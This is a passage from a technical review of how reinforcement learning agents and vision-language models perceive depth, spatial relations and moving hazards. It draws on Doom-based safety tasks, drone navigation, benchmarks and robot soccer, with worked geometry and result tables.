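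If an agent's main difficulty is inferring the layout of a scene from the image, giving it depth information should help, and a depth map did raise reward in HASARD. Another experiment in Doom also suggests that depth helps, though it is much less conclusive than it looks.

*Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt, 2026) describes a very small network trained to imitate about two hours of one person's play. The player stands in a circular arena while enemies approach from all sides. The network received each frame as a grid of 40 by 25 characters representing brightness, along with the depth of each cell from the game's own data. Four general-purpose language models received the same information as text. The small network survived for an average of 388 decisions out of a possible 525 and killed 178 enemies in ten episodes. GPT-4o-mini, which survived longest among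 the language models, lasted 104 decisions and killed none.

Every player in this comparison had depth information, so it can't show how much that information helps. The only evidence for its value is one figure from preliminary experiments, in which GPT-4o-mini survived only 54 decisions without depth. Golchinfar and colleagues conclude that depth is crucial. Their explanation is sensible. Brightness is a rough guide to distance in Doom, but a bright cell could be a nearby wall or a distant lamp. However, they don't say how many episodes the figure covers or whether everything else was the same, and they report no results for their own network without depth.

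Speed also explains much of the small network's lead. It took 31 milliseconds to make a decision, while the language models took between 0.6 and 13 seconds, and the game kept running in the meantime. When Golchinfar and colleagues made each decision last five times as long, the small network survived 33 decisions and GPT-4o-mini survived 30, so a survival advantage of more than three to one almost disappeared. The small network still killed ten enemies while GPT-4o-mini killed none, so it had learned something about fighting that GPT-4o-mini lacked.

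### Having depth and knowing what to do with it

An agent with a perfect depth map still has to turn thousands of distances into a decision. Jin and Shimada (2026) studied this step in *DeRep*, using a simulated quadrotor that had to cross a 40-metre field of obstacles. The quadrotor received the direction of its goal, its own motion and a depth image of 80 by 60 pixels, which removed the ambiguity between size and distance.

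Jin and Shimada compared ways of training the encoder, the part of the network that compresses the depth image into 256 numbers. They pretrained some encoders on about 1.15 million depth images from scanned buildings, then froze them and trained the rest of the network with PPO. One encoder learned to reconstruct the depth image. Another learned to predict a small overhead map showing which parts of the floor the robot could reach and how many steps away each part was. A third, DeRep, learned both tasks. For comparison, one more encoder was not pretrained and learned together with the policy, from reward alone.

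The table gives the percentage of flights that reached the goal without a collision, averaged over three training runs. Training did not include the concave obstacles, such as L-shaped and U-shaped walls.

| What the encoder learned from | Familiar obstacles | Concave obstacles | Heavily corrupted depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 33.5 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Reconstructing depth | 67.3 | 31.2 | 35.0 |
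| Predicting reachable floor | 68.7 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| Both (DeRep) | 84.0 | 52.5 | 50.1 |

The agent that learned from reward alone failed on two flights out of three, even though every frame included depth. It was at a disadvantage partly because it never saw the 1.15 million extra images, and its results varied widely between training runs. The pretrained encoders are easier to compare because they had the same design and the same images. The encoder trained only on reconstruction preserved distances most accurately, with about half of DeRep's reconstruction error, but its success rate was almost 17 points lower than DeRep's, so a policy evidently needs more from its encoder than accurate distances.

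The benefit depends on privileged information, because the maps of reachable floor were computed from the simulator's data on each building. The encoders also work from single frames, and the simulated tests cover the shape of obstacles but not their movement. Jin and Shimada flew a real quadrotor past a person walking through the room, and it reached its goal without a collision, but they leave a proper study of moving obstacles to future work.

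Among the unfamiliar shapes, concave obstacles showed the clearest difference between the encoders. From inside a U-shaped wall, the open space ahead can look like the best way forward until the robot reaches the back. A depth image gives the distance to each visible part of the wall, but the agent still has to work out that the parts join up and leave no way through.

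## Working out where objects are relative to each other

To shoot a barrel safely in Detonator's Dilemma, the agent has to know how far the barrel is from the nearest creature. HASARD's developers write on its website that success in this task requires judging such relations accurately, and that they can be difficult to infer from raw images. The difficulty depends largely on direction. Even at low resolution, the agent can measure a gap across the image fairly well, but a gap of the same length running away from the camera may change the image by a single pixel.

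### From patches of colour to a distance between objects

The agent first has to separate the objects from the background. According to ZDoom Wiki's *Classes:ExplosiveBarrel*, a barrel is 20 units wide and 42 high. From 500 units away, it covers about 2.6 columns and 4 rows of the network's image, or roughly 10 of its 9,216 pixels. If a creature stands partly in front of it, the two form one small patch of colour, and the agent has to learn that the patch contains both something to shoot and something to protect.

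Next it has to locate each object. Depth comes from the cues in the previous section. The sideways position follows from the same pinhole geometry:

X = uZ / f,

where u is the number of columns between the object and the centre of the image, Z is the depth and f is 64 pixels. An object 10 columns to the right of centre at a depth of 500 is therefore 78 units to the right of the camera's line of sight.

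With both positions worked out, the straight-line distance between the objects is

√((X₁ − X₂)² + (Z₁ − Z₂)²).

If both objects are in the same image, the distance between them does not depend on which way the camera points, because turning the camera changes all four coordinates but rotates the two positions together.

### A barrel, a bystander and a blast of 128 units

DoomWiki's *Barrel* gives the blast radius as 128 units and the damage, in hit points, as 128 minus the distance. ZDoom Wiki's *A_Explode*, which documents the function that sets off the explosion, also gives a default of 128. According to Fandom's *File:Radius attack*, the engine measures the gap between the barrel's centre and the victim's along each horizontal axis, takes the larger gap and subtracts the victim's radius. A bystander 40 units wide is therefore in danger until its centre is 148 units from the barrel's along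 one of the axes. HASARD could override these settings, but the defaults give a realistic scale.

Suppose the agent is looking along one of the map's axes at a barrel 500 units straight ahead, with a bystander right next to it. The bystander can get from the most dangerous position to a safe one by walking 148 units either to the side or directly away from the agent. Walking to the side moves its image 19 columns, while walking away shrinks its image from 5.1 pixels wide to 4.0.

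Measurement errors also affect depth much more than sideways position. A one-pixel error in an object's position shifts its estimated location sideways by 500/64, or about 8 units. A one-pixel error in the width of a 40-unit object changes its estimated depth by about 98 units, according to the depth-error formula in the previous section. The estimated gap between two objects includes an error from each. If these errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 11 units sideways and 138 in depth, more than the blast radius.

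This calculation understates the error, because it treats the barrel as 40 units wide too. The barrel is actually 20 units wide, so an error of one pixel changes its estimated distance by 195 units, and the combined error rises to 218 units. From the widths alone, the agent can't tell whether a bystander behind the barrel is in danger.

Errors that affect both objects equally distort the estimated gap between them much less. If the agent overestimates every distance by 10 per cent, it judges a barrel 500 units away to be at 550 and a bystander 600 units away to be at 660, so the gap grows only from 100 to 110. A tilted camera similarly shifts the bases of both objects by about the same number of rows, so the difference between their rows changes little. But that difference is tiny. The feet of a bystander beside the barrel appear 3.9 rows below the horizon, and those of a bystander 148 units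 farther back appear 3.0 rows below it.

The agent can reduce this problem by moving. If it halves its distance to the barrel, the combined depth error falls from 218 units to about 55. It can also walk a quarter of the way round the barrel, so that the gap that extended away from the camera now extends across the picture. Both moves take time, and the creatures keep wandering meanwhile.

A more cautious agent could avoid the depth comparison. If a bystander appears more than 30 columns to the side of that barrel, it is out of reach of the blast at any depth. An agent that shoots only when every visible creature is at least that far to the side needs only a rough idea of its own distance to the barrel. But it passes up every barrel with a creature far behind it in the same direction, losing reward that an agent with better depth perception could collect safely.

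### What the barrel can reach and the agent can't see

Occlusion affects the agent's view and the blast separately. According to Fandom, the engine checks for a clear line from the explosion to each possible victim, and a victim behind a wall takes no damage. An agent looking through a doorway may see a barrel in the next room but not the creature beside it, because the door frame blocks the view. Shooting the barrel still injures the creature, since nothing stands between them. If a thin wall separates a barrel from a creature and the agent sees the wall end-on, both are visible and close together, but the creature is safe. In both cases, the agent has to work out whether anything blocks the line between the barrel and the creature, as well as what blocks its own view.

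Nearby barrels can extend an explosion's reach. A barrel has 20 hit points, so an explosion sets off a second barrel if their centres are within 118 units of each other along both axes. The second explosion can then damage a bystander up to 148 units farther away. A bystander might therefore take damage 266 units from the barrel the agent shoots. To foresee this, the agent has to judge both the distance between the barrels and the distance from the second barrel to the bystander.

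Objects can also leave the image when the agent turns. Suppose the agent faces east with a barrel 500 units ahead, then turns 60 degrees to the left. The barrel is now 250 units ahead and 433 to the right, which puts it outside the 90-degree field of view. These positions are viewer-centred, so they change whenever the agent turns or moves. A world-centred position uses axes fixed to the map, so it changes only if the object moves.

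If a creature now comes into view, the agent has to compare its position with the remembered position of the barrel. The two come from different camera directions, so the agent must first express them in the same frame. For an agent at (a, b) whose heading is θ, measured anticlockwise from east, an object Z units ahead and X units to the right has the world-centred position

x = a + Z cos θ + X sin θ,
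y = b + Z sin θ − X cos θ.

With a and b both zero, this gives (500, 0) for the barrel before and after the turn. A recurrent network could store positions in this form, or it could store them relative to the camera and update them all whenever the agent moves. Either way, it needs information about how the agent has moved.

The blind agents in Wijmans and colleagues' experiments had a sensor for their own movement, but an agent that receives only images has to infer its movement from its actions and the changes in the image. If it misjudges a turn by 5 degrees, it places a newly seen creature, 500 units away, about 44 units from its true position. The same error would not change the distance between two objects seen in one image, because it would rotate both together.

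Doom's blasts are squares aligned with the map's axes, so the axes matter even when an agent judges positions within a single image. A bystander 180 units from a barrel takes no damage if the line between them runs along an axis, but loses about 21 hit points if it runs diagonally, because the gap along each axis is then only 127 units. An agent that doesn't know how its view lines up with the map has to leave a wider margin.

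### How well pretrained models handle spatial relations

Three studies from 2026 offer evidence on these skills, but they evaluated pretrained models that answer questions or play games rather than training an agent from scratch on first-person images. Their results show what a model can learn about space from huge collections of images and text, which may differ from what an agent learns in one game.

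Visual perception remains a weak point of otherwise very capable models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, some of them with images. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols.

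The 73 per cent figure is a share of errors, so it depends on how many of the prompts involve images. The researchers also kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. In one of their published examples, the model must count mugs without steam, and in another it must name the colours of letters in a neon sign. Neither task requires judging distance. The result is therefore better evidence of a general weakness in vision than of a specific weakness in spatial relations.

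*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests spatial relations directly. Its 3,862 questions, based on scans of 182 real scenes, cover directions, distances, what is visible from where and which objects would move together. Many also require the model to imagine a change, such as moving one object or rotating the whole layout, and answer as if it had happened. In 13 of the 16 question types, two groups of objects appear in separate photographs, so the model has to combine views.

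The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0 per cent, compared with 87.2 for people and 25.9 for random answers. Imagining a change to a single object was particularly hard. Gemini scored 45.3 per cent after such a change and 67.1 per cent on unchanged scenes, although the mix of questions also differed. It scored 69.4 per cent on questions about direction after a rotation of the whole layout, which preserves the distances between objects.

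Li and colleagues also compared three frames of reference on the direction questions.

| Model | Relative to the camera | Relative to another object | Relative to fixed axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 53.9 | 48.3 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 45.7 | 39.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.5 | 24.0 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.3 | 16.2 | 31.7 |

All four did worst when they had to take another object's standpoint, a task similar to judging what a blast can reach from the barrel's position. The larger models had no extra trouble with fixed axes, but performance in that frame depended on a continuous series of views. Removing the photographs that linked the two groups of objects lowered average accuracy across six models by 5.3 points for fixed axes and by less than 2 points for the other frames.

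Li and colleagues found that adding a text description of the scene's three-dimensional data helped the stronger models most. It raised accuracy by 30.7 points for proprietary models and 10.9 for general-purpose open ones, but lowered it by 3.3 for models specially trained on spatial tasks. The description covered the scene before the change, so the models still had to work out the consequences. Li and colleagues conclude that recovering the layout from images is a main bottleneck for the stronger models. Dan's finding in *CueClash* that models answered almost perfectly once they had ground coordinates is consistent with this. The smaller gain for open models suggests that they also have trouble reasoning about a layout.

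Supervised training on similar questions can remove much of the deficit. Training on questions from other scenes raised Qwen3-VL-4B from 34.0 to 65.7 per cent, above every untrained model. With reinforcement learning it reached only 37.7 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that the questions were too hard for the model to earn reward consistently, but they also used lower learning rates and trained fewer parameters in that run. Supervised training raised the average on six other benchmarks by less than 5 points, so most of what the model learned was specific to these questions.

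In *See, Symbolize, Act*, Baghel and Chopra (2026) examined whether object coordinates help models act. They tested three models released in 2024 and 2025 on Atari games, a simulated kitchen and a ViZDoom scenario in which the player stands still and shoots approaching enemies. The game paused for each decision, so response speed didn't matter. The table shows kills over 600 frames in ViZDoom.

| What the model received | Claude-4-Sonnet | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4o |
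|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| Image and the model's own coordinates | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Image and true coordinates | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| True coordinates only | 12 | 12 | 3 |

True coordinates helped Claude most, since it had done worst with the image alone. GPT-4o and Gemini gained only one or two kills, which is weak evidence from two random seeds. When the models extracted the coordinates from the image themselves, Claude still improved, but GPT-4o and Gemini got worse. Inaccurate coordinates can do more harm than removing the image, since Gemini killed three times as many enemies with true coordinates and no image as it did with the image and its own coordinates.

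Baghel and Chopra attribute the difference between models to how accurately each one finds objects. On a set of difficult Atari frames, Claude scored 0.715 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented objects, while Gemini scored 0.189 and GPT-4o 0.124. This fits the ViZDoom results, although they didn't report the same measurement there. Claude also did better on larger images, averaging 0.31 on frames at Atari's original resolution and 0.68 on enlarged copies. Enlarging a frame adds no detail, so the small frames already contained the information that the model failed to extract.

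The shooting scenario mainly requires knowing the direction of each enemy from the player. The kitchen task, where the agent must collect food and place it on a particular surface, depends more on how objects are arranged. Adding true coordinates to the image raised Claude's score from −1 to 11, Gemini's from 5 to 10 and GPT-4o's from 7 to 9. With the coordinates but no image, Claude scored 3, Gemini −3 and GPT-4o −1, so the coordinates could not replace the image in this task.

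## Predicting where a moving hazard will be

An agent that fires a rocket across a large room in Doom has to estimate where objects will be when the rocket lands, most of a second later, as well as where they are now.

### Getting speed from still images

One image shows only positions, so the agent has to compare two to estimate velocity. If a creature is at column 40 now and was at column 38 four ticks ago (a tick is one step of Doom's clock, 1/35 of a second), it is moving right at half a column per tick. To make this comparison, the agent needs some way to keep the earlier observation.

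Frame stacking is one way to give the network information about motion. The network receives the last few images together, as if they were extra colour channels, so its first layer can compare the same patch of the scene at different moments. A stack of four HASARD images would contain 110,592 numbers, and anything older than the oldest image would be lost.

The other way is recurrent memory. Tomilin and colleagues give their network a single image per decision, which it compresses and passes to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a layer with 512 values of memory. For each value h, the unit computes a candidate replacement c and a gate z between 0 and 1, then sets

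h ← (1 − z)h + zc.

When z is near 1, the new value replaces the old one, and when z is near 0, the old value stays, which lets the network keep a creature's last position until the next image arrives. The memory can last a whole episode, but the agent trains on segments of 32 decisions, or about 3.7 seconds, so it gets no direct training signal for remembering anything longer.

A recurrent network compresses each image before comparing it with earlier ones, so it can detect a shift of one or two pixels only if the compression preserves it. This need not be a serious handicap, since Hausknecht and Stone's recurrent network received one frame at a time and performed about as well on standard Atari games as a network with stacked frames.

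The time between decisions matters too. HASARD's agents repeat each action for four ticks (frame skip), so they decide 8.75 times a second. A creature that moves half a pixel per tick therefore moves two pixels between the images the agent sees, which makes the movement easier to detect. But the agent can't change its action between those images. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes an enemy projectile in the Atari game *Assault* that hits the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears. At HASARD's rate, an agent would have time for one or two decisions before the hit.

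### Separating the object's movement from the agent's

An object can move across the image because it is moving or because the agent is. Take an object near the centre of the image at depth Z, moving right at v units per tick. If the agent steps B units to the right and turns right by a small angle φ (in radians) over T ticks, the object shifts to the right by about

f(vT − B)/Z − fφ pixels.

With f at 64, a turn of two degrees shifts the picture by 2.2 pixels. A target 600 units away that moves 5 units per tick shifts by 2.1 pixels between decisions, so when an agent turns to follow it, the target stays still in the picture and the background moves.

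Turning is fairly easy to correct for because it shifts near and far objects alike, so the agent can subtract the background's movement from the target's. In Collateral Damage the agent can turn but not walk, so this is the only correction it needs to make for its own movement.

For an agent that walks, the correction depends on depth, so an error in estimated depth causes an error in estimated speed. Suppose the agent sidesteps 32 units between decisions while a creature stands still 400 units away. The creature shifts by 5.1 pixels in the image. If the agent estimates the distance as 500 units, it predicts a shift of 4.1 pixels. It then attributes the remaining pixel to the creature's own movement and estimates that the creature is walking at 2 units per tick.

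Optical flow, the displacement of each image point between two frames, mixes the two kinds of movement in the same way. Giving it to agents helped only slightly in earlier experiments.

### Time to contact

For an object coming straight at the agent, the image reveals the time to impact even if the agent knows neither the object's size nor its distance. The object's width in the image is p = fW/Z. If it approaches at speed V, its width grows at the rate fWV/Z². Dividing the width by its rate of growth gives

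τ = (fW/Z) / (fWV/Z²) = Z/V,

which is the time to contact. The focal length and the true width cancel out. Angular size works equally well for small objects, because it is nearly proportional to width in the image.

If an object approaching at constant speed is p₁ pixels wide in one image and p₂ pixels wide in another taken T ticks later, it will reach the camera Tp₁/(p₂ − p₁) ticks after the second image. For example, a creature 40 units wide that approaches at 8 units per tick moves from 256 to 224 units away in 4 ticks, and its width in the image grows from 10 to 11.43 pixels. The formula gives 4 × 10 / 1.43 = 28 ticks, which matches the actual time of 224 / 8 = 28 ticks.

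The growth is so small that a one-pixel error can put the estimate anywhere from 16 to 93 ticks. If the agent waits 16 ticks between the two measurements, the width doubles to 20 pixels and the same error puts the estimate between 15 and 18 ticks, when the true value is 16. However, waiting leaves the agent less time to use the estimate.

The formula also assumes a constant closing speed, so it overestimates the time left if the creature is accelerating. It is also wrong when the creature's image changes size for any reason other than approach or retreat. Doom draws creatures as flat pictures that change as they walk and turn, so a creature that turns to face the agent may widen by a pixel without coming any closer. A short time to contact does not always mean a collision, because a creature that will pass well to one side also grows in the image. Such a creature drifts away from its original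 direction as it approaches, while one on a collision course stays in the same direction.

An alarm that responds to every sudden change in the image would go off constantly, so it helps to require persistent evidence. *CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026) is a camera-based alarm for off-road robots that compares the view along the robot's path with the views one and two seconds earlier. It subtracts a fixed allowance from each frame's risk score and adds up the results over successive frames, so that an isolated spike fades. With every method tuned to the same target of ten false alarms an hour, it detected 85 of 142 hazardous events, and the best alternative detected 26. But the hazards were terrain, so the robot only had to anticipate the result of its own driving.

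Time to contact doesn't help with a target that crosses the view at a constant distance, because its width in the image doesn't change. To hit such a target, the agent needs to know the target's sideways speed and usually its distance.

### Hitting a crossing target in Collateral Damage

The hostile targets in Collateral Damage move from side to side while neutral bystanders wander among them. At Level 2, these creatures are 400 to 600 units away.

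Suppose a target is 600 units straight ahead and moves sideways at 5 units per tick, while the rocket flies at 20. These speeds are illustrative, since the settings for HASARD list target speeds without units. The rocket takes 600/20 = 30 ticks to arrive, and in that time the target moves 150 units. The exact figures are 31 ticks and 155 units, because the rocket has to fly slightly farther to hit the moving target. At that distance, 150 units spans 16 columns of the image, so the agent has to fire 16 columns ahead of the target.

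The agent can estimate the target's speed by comparing two successive images. The target moves 20 units between decisions, which is 2.1 pixels. If the agent mismeasures this displacement by one pixel, its speed estimate is off by 2.3 units per tick, which misplaces the aim by about 70 units over 30 ticks. A target 60 units wide extends only 30 units to either side of its centre, so the rocket misses and explodes against something else, possibly near a bystander.

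The general formula for the error in the aim is

Z² Δp / (f s T),

where Δp is the error in pixels, s the speed of the rocket and T the time between the images. As with depth, the error grows with the square of the distance. It is 31 units at a distance of 400, and 108 at 744, the greatest distance in Level 3.

Observing the target for longer reduces the error. The table compares two methods. One uses only the first and last images, again with a one-pixel error in the displacement. The other fits a straight line through the target's positions in all the images, assuming independent errors of the same typical size in each.

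| Images used | Time between first and last | Error in aim from first and last only | Typical error in aim from a fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 ticks | 70 units | 70 units |
| 3 | 8 ticks | 35 units | 35 units |
| 5 | 16 ticks | 18 units | 16 units |
| 9 | 32 ticks | 9 units | 6 units |

Most of the improvement comes from the longer interval and only a little from averaging. Averaging helps because the target's movement changes how its position rounds to whole pixels. However, watching for 32 ticks takes almost a second, and the calculation assumes the target keeps moving the same way throughout.

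Errors in distance matter less here. A one-pixel error in the width of a 60-unit target changes its estimated distance by 94 units, so the agent misjudges the flight time by about 5 ticks and the aim by about 23 units.

However, an agent in HASARD may not need to measure speed or distance. The number of columns it has to aim ahead is

(fv/Z) × (Z/s) = fv/s,

and the distance cancels out. A target twice as far away moves half as fast across the image, but the rocket takes twice as long to reach it. The settings give one target speed for each level, so an agent trained on a single level could learn to fire a fixed number of columns ahead, with a small correction for targets off to the side. It would only have to see whether the target is moving left or right, and a displacement of 2.1 pixels reveals that even with an error of one pixel. Predicting the target's position is therefore much less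 demanding visually than it first appears, unless targets move at different speeds or at an angle.

The bystanders are harder to predict because they move at random, but they are slow enough that the agent can allow for their movement with a margin. A bystander that walks at 1 unit per tick will be within 30 units of its present position when the rocket arrives. The agent also has to allow for the blast, and the necessary distance depends on the level because the cost counts only bystanders killed. If the rocket causes Doom's default blast damage, a healthy bystander 40 units wide dies within 88 units of the explosion at Level 1, where it has 60 hit points, and within 128 units at Level 3, where it has 20. PPO-PID's reward falls from 43 at Level 1 to 15 at Level 3, but the levels also differ in the number of targets, so the whole drop can't be attributed to prediction.

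### Fixed paths, random destinations and hazards that react

A forecast based on past movement is only as good as the rule that decides where the hazard goes next.

When an entity repeats a fixed path, an agent that has learned the path only needs to recognise where on it the entity is and which way it is heading. The hostile targets in Collateral Damage come close to this, since they travel between set points on the left and right. Suppose those points are 600 units apart and a target covers 150 units during the rocket's flight. The target will then turn round before the rocket arrives in a quarter of shots fired at random moments. An agent that has learned where targets turn can avoid this by not firing when a target is about to turn.

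Other entities move towards randomly chosen destinations. In Detonator's Dilemma there are seven patrol points, and every five seconds the game draws a new one for each creature. If all seven are equally likely, the chance that a creature gets a different destination within the next second is 1/5 × 6/7, or about 17 per cent. Over the next five seconds it is 86 per cent. The agent could do better by learning the timing. If the game redraws all destinations at once, as Tomilin and colleagues' description suggests, an agent that sees several creatures turn together can infer that none will change course for nearly five seconds. The agent also doesn't have to predict very far ahead in this task, because a pistol bullet in Doom hits immediately.

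Some entities react to the agent, so their future movement depends on what the agent does. A pedestrian might stop if an approaching car keeps its speed and cross if it slows down. The driver needs a separate forecast for each option and could not learn to make these forecasts by watching pedestrians from a parked car. As the paper describes them, the creatures in the two HASARD tasks follow their routes regardless of the agent, so these tasks don't test this kind of prediction.

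When movement is random or reactive, the agent needs a distribution over possible positions instead of a single forecast. For example, if a bystander at a junction is equally likely to move 150 units left or right, the average future position is the junction, where the bystander won't be. An agent that only kept its rockets away from the junction might treat the left as safe and fire there, with a 50 per cent chance of hitting the bystander.

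The agent doesn't have to represent the distribution explicitly, but its choices have to reflect it. With a price λ on each unit of cost, a shot is worthwhile if

P(hit) − λ P(bystander killed) > 0,

assuming that a hit earns 1 and at most one bystander is at risk. If λ is 2 and the chance of a hit is 60 per cent, the agent should fire when the risk to the bystander is 25 per cent and hold its fire when it is 35 per cent. An agent that sees everything perfectly but misjudges these probabilities will still cause harm.

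### When to predict and when to react

An agent needs to predict only over the period in which it can't correct its action. It can't steer a rocket after launch, but while walking it can look again at the next decision and change direction. The simplest reactive strategy for a pursuer is to head for the target's current position.

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target*, analyse the choice between chasing a target and heading it off. In their model, the agent receives information about the target's course and commits to all its movements in advance. It then pays for effort, for distance from the target along the way and for missing the target at the end. If there is no charge for distance along the way and no discounting, the best strategy is a straight line at constant speed towards the target's predicted final position. The agent covers a fraction

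g / (α/T + g)

of the way there, where g is the weight on finishing close to the target, α the weight on effort and T the time available. With g nine times as large as α/T, it goes 90 per cent of the way. A heavy charge for distance along the way makes chasing optimal instead.

Researchers who study animals have suggested that chasing also suits targets whose movement is hard to predict. Vastola and Rajan's model doesn't test this, because the information the agent receives fully determines the target's course. But the model does explain why agents learn to reach the target before they learn to take an efficient route. Every movement shifts the final position, so learning from a miss corrects all the movements in the same direction at once, while the details of the route depend on weaker signals.

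Randomness in the hazards has a clearer effect in *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues, 2026), where an agent had to cross a field 100 units long without touching the areas swept by rotating sprinklers. The sprinklers either turned at a constant 10 degrees per second or changed speed at random between 5 and 15 degrees per second. The agent could see either the whole field or only the sprinklers within 20 units.

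The table compares PPO with classical planners, which search through possible sequences of moves, by the percentage of 1,000 attempts that succeeded. A* search needs to know how the hazards will move, so UCT replaces it for random rotation. UCT samples possible futures and had a fixed amount of computing time for each decision.

| Sprinklers | Method | Full view | Limited view |
|---|---|---|---|
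| Constant speed | A* | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Constant speed | PPO | 85.3 | 81.3 |
| Random speed | UCT, 0.01 seconds per decision | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| Random speed | UCT, 1 second per decision | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| Random speed | PPO | 76.3 | 75.9 |

Planning was clearly better when the hazards were predictable. With random speeds, PPO did about as well as the slower version of UCT while taking less than 3 milliseconds per decision, and its successful paths were about a quarter shorter. Iceland and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the hazards' movement matters more than a limited view. The drop from A* to UCT exaggerates the difference because the method changes along with the hazards. PPO's results, which allow a fairer comparison, support the conclusion but show a smaller difference. Its success rate fell by 9 points when the speeds became random and by 4 when the view became limited.

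The sprinklers' speed changed randomly by about half a degree per second at each step. If a step lasts one second, these changes add up to a typical error in the predicted angle of about 10 degrees after ten steps and, ignoring the limits on speed, nearly 50 degrees after thirty. A detailed plan for the whole crossing is therefore of little use, but a policy that reacts to each new observation can cope.

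The PPO agent received overhead images centred on itself rather than a first-person view. It had no memory, but it didn't need one to estimate a sprinkler's speed, because the sprinkler's colour apparently encoded its speed when speeds varied. The agent still failed on nearly a quarter of attempts with random sprinklers, so predicting where a hazard will be can be difficult even when perceiving it is easy.

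### Motion errors in general-purpose models

Vision-language models have trouble with movement even in simple two-dimensional games. Fu and colleagues tested them on 20 Atari games, almost none of them first-person. The game paused while a model generated its response, so slow responses didn't lower its score. Each prompt included recent frames, so the models had information about movement.

A newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then examined 300 turns played by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found failures in 106 of them. The largest group was 41 failures in motion or trajectory prediction, of which 32 were errors about how things were moving and 9 about where they would go. Another 27 concerned decisions and control, 19 spatial relations and 15 visual perception. In one *Breakout* failure, Gemini described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the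 left, and moved its paddle the wrong way.

These counts are only a rough guide because they come from one model's reading of five turns per game for each player. Results on a set of questions with known answers also suggest a weakness on movement. Across model settings, accuracy was 61 to 100 per cent on questions about objects in a single frame and 47 to 74 per cent on questions about movement. Part of the gap arises because the movement questions sometimes had more answers to choose from. Claude did slightly better on movement than on single frames. The weakness also seems to be shrinking, since GPT-5.6-Sol got 93 per cent of the movement questions right.

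More history didn't always help. Fu and colleagues retested 28 cases in which a model had misjudged where objects were. The model misjudged spatial relations in 39 per cent of cases when given the full history, compared with 11 per cent when given only the current frame. In *Freeway*, for example, GPT-5.4 said that a car was still to the right of the player's chicken after the car had passed to the left. A model that is given earlier frames to estimate speed can therefore mistake one of them for the current frame.

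Reinforcement learning agents, each trained on a single game, came first in 14 of the 16 games where Fu and colleagues could include them. Training on one game can evidently teach an agent to handle movement that much larger general models handle badly.

### Robot soccer: following a ball without being told to

In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) trained small humanoid robots to play one-against-one soccer. The robots learned to follow moving objects using their own cameras. Each robot received images from a camera on its head, reduced to 40 by 30 pixels, and readings from its joints and motion sensor. A recurrent network mapped these inputs directly to the robot's movements. Training took place in simulation, with realistic backgrounds reconstructed from photographs of the real pitch.

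The reward was the same as in earlier work with robots that received exact positions, and included nothing for finding the ball or keeping it in view. The robots still learned to turn on the spot until they found the ball, and to move their heads to follow it. In one test, a simulated robot could move only its head while a ball rolled away at up to 1 metre per second. The robot kept the ball in view, whereas a robot with a fixed head often lost it.

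The network's internal activity also held information about objects that were no longer in view. Tirumala and colleagues trained a simple readout to predict positions from this activity, as a distribution over the pitch. The readout located the ball accurately and followed its movement even after the robot had kicked it out of view, which requires some estimate of its speed. It also located the opponent, but less accurately, perhaps partly because an opponent can change direction at will. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

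In simulation, the robots with cameras scored in 86 per cent of penalty attempts, compared with 82 per cent for robots given exact positions. On real robots, the figures were 40 and 58 per cent, from only 20 attempts each. The opponent stood still in these tests, so they don't measure how well the robots predicted its movement.

The robots received no separate reward for following the ball. During training, however, the critic, which estimates future reward, received the true positions and speeds of the ball and the opponent. This gave the policy more accurate feedback than images alone would have allowed, and the robots didn't need the critic after training.

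Later systems have mostly added explicit training on the ball's position. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, gave their policy the output of a ball detector instead of raw images. The policy learned to estimate the ball's true position from the last second of noisy detections. This cut the error in the last second before a kick from 34 to 19 centimetres, which is less than the length of the robot's 23-centimetre foot. When the ball rolled out of view, the robot turned towards where the ball was heading. It still followed the ball when the researchers removed the reward for doing so, as Tirumala and colleagues' robots had.

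When Wang and colleagues trained the policy without the position estimate and fitted a readout afterwards, the readout's predictions were no more accurate than the raw detections. The reward was enough to train the robot to look at the ball, but not to train its memory to filter out the noise in the detections. The team that used the full system won the adult-size humanoid league at RoboCup 2025 and the World Humanoid Robot Games the same year, scoring 76 goals and conceding 11.

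*Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trained kicking on both rolling and stationary balls. In *DAVIS*, Jin, Huo and colleagues (2026) returned to controlling the robot directly from an image, this time a depth image from a camera on its head. Unlike the 2024 robots, theirs earned reward for keeping the ball in view, and they trained their network to predict the ball's position, using labels from the simulator. The table shows the success rate in simulation when they changed parts of the system.

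| System | Penalty kick | Free kick | Dribbling round poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| No predicted positions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head fixed in place | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Head follows a rule: look at the ball | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0 |

The simple rule worked about as well as learned head movement for kicking a stationary ball, but failed completely at dribbling. Jin and colleagues conclude that a robot has to learn to move its head together with the rest of its body when the ball keeps moving.

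The dribbling robot's policy sees one depth image at a time and has no memory of earlier ones, although it does have a short history of its own joint movements. It therefore can't measure the ball's speed by comparing images, yet it dribbles successfully in most attempts. The ball stays close and the robot gets a new depth image 15 times a second, so it can correct its course as the ball moves.

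## Learning to see from reward and cost signals

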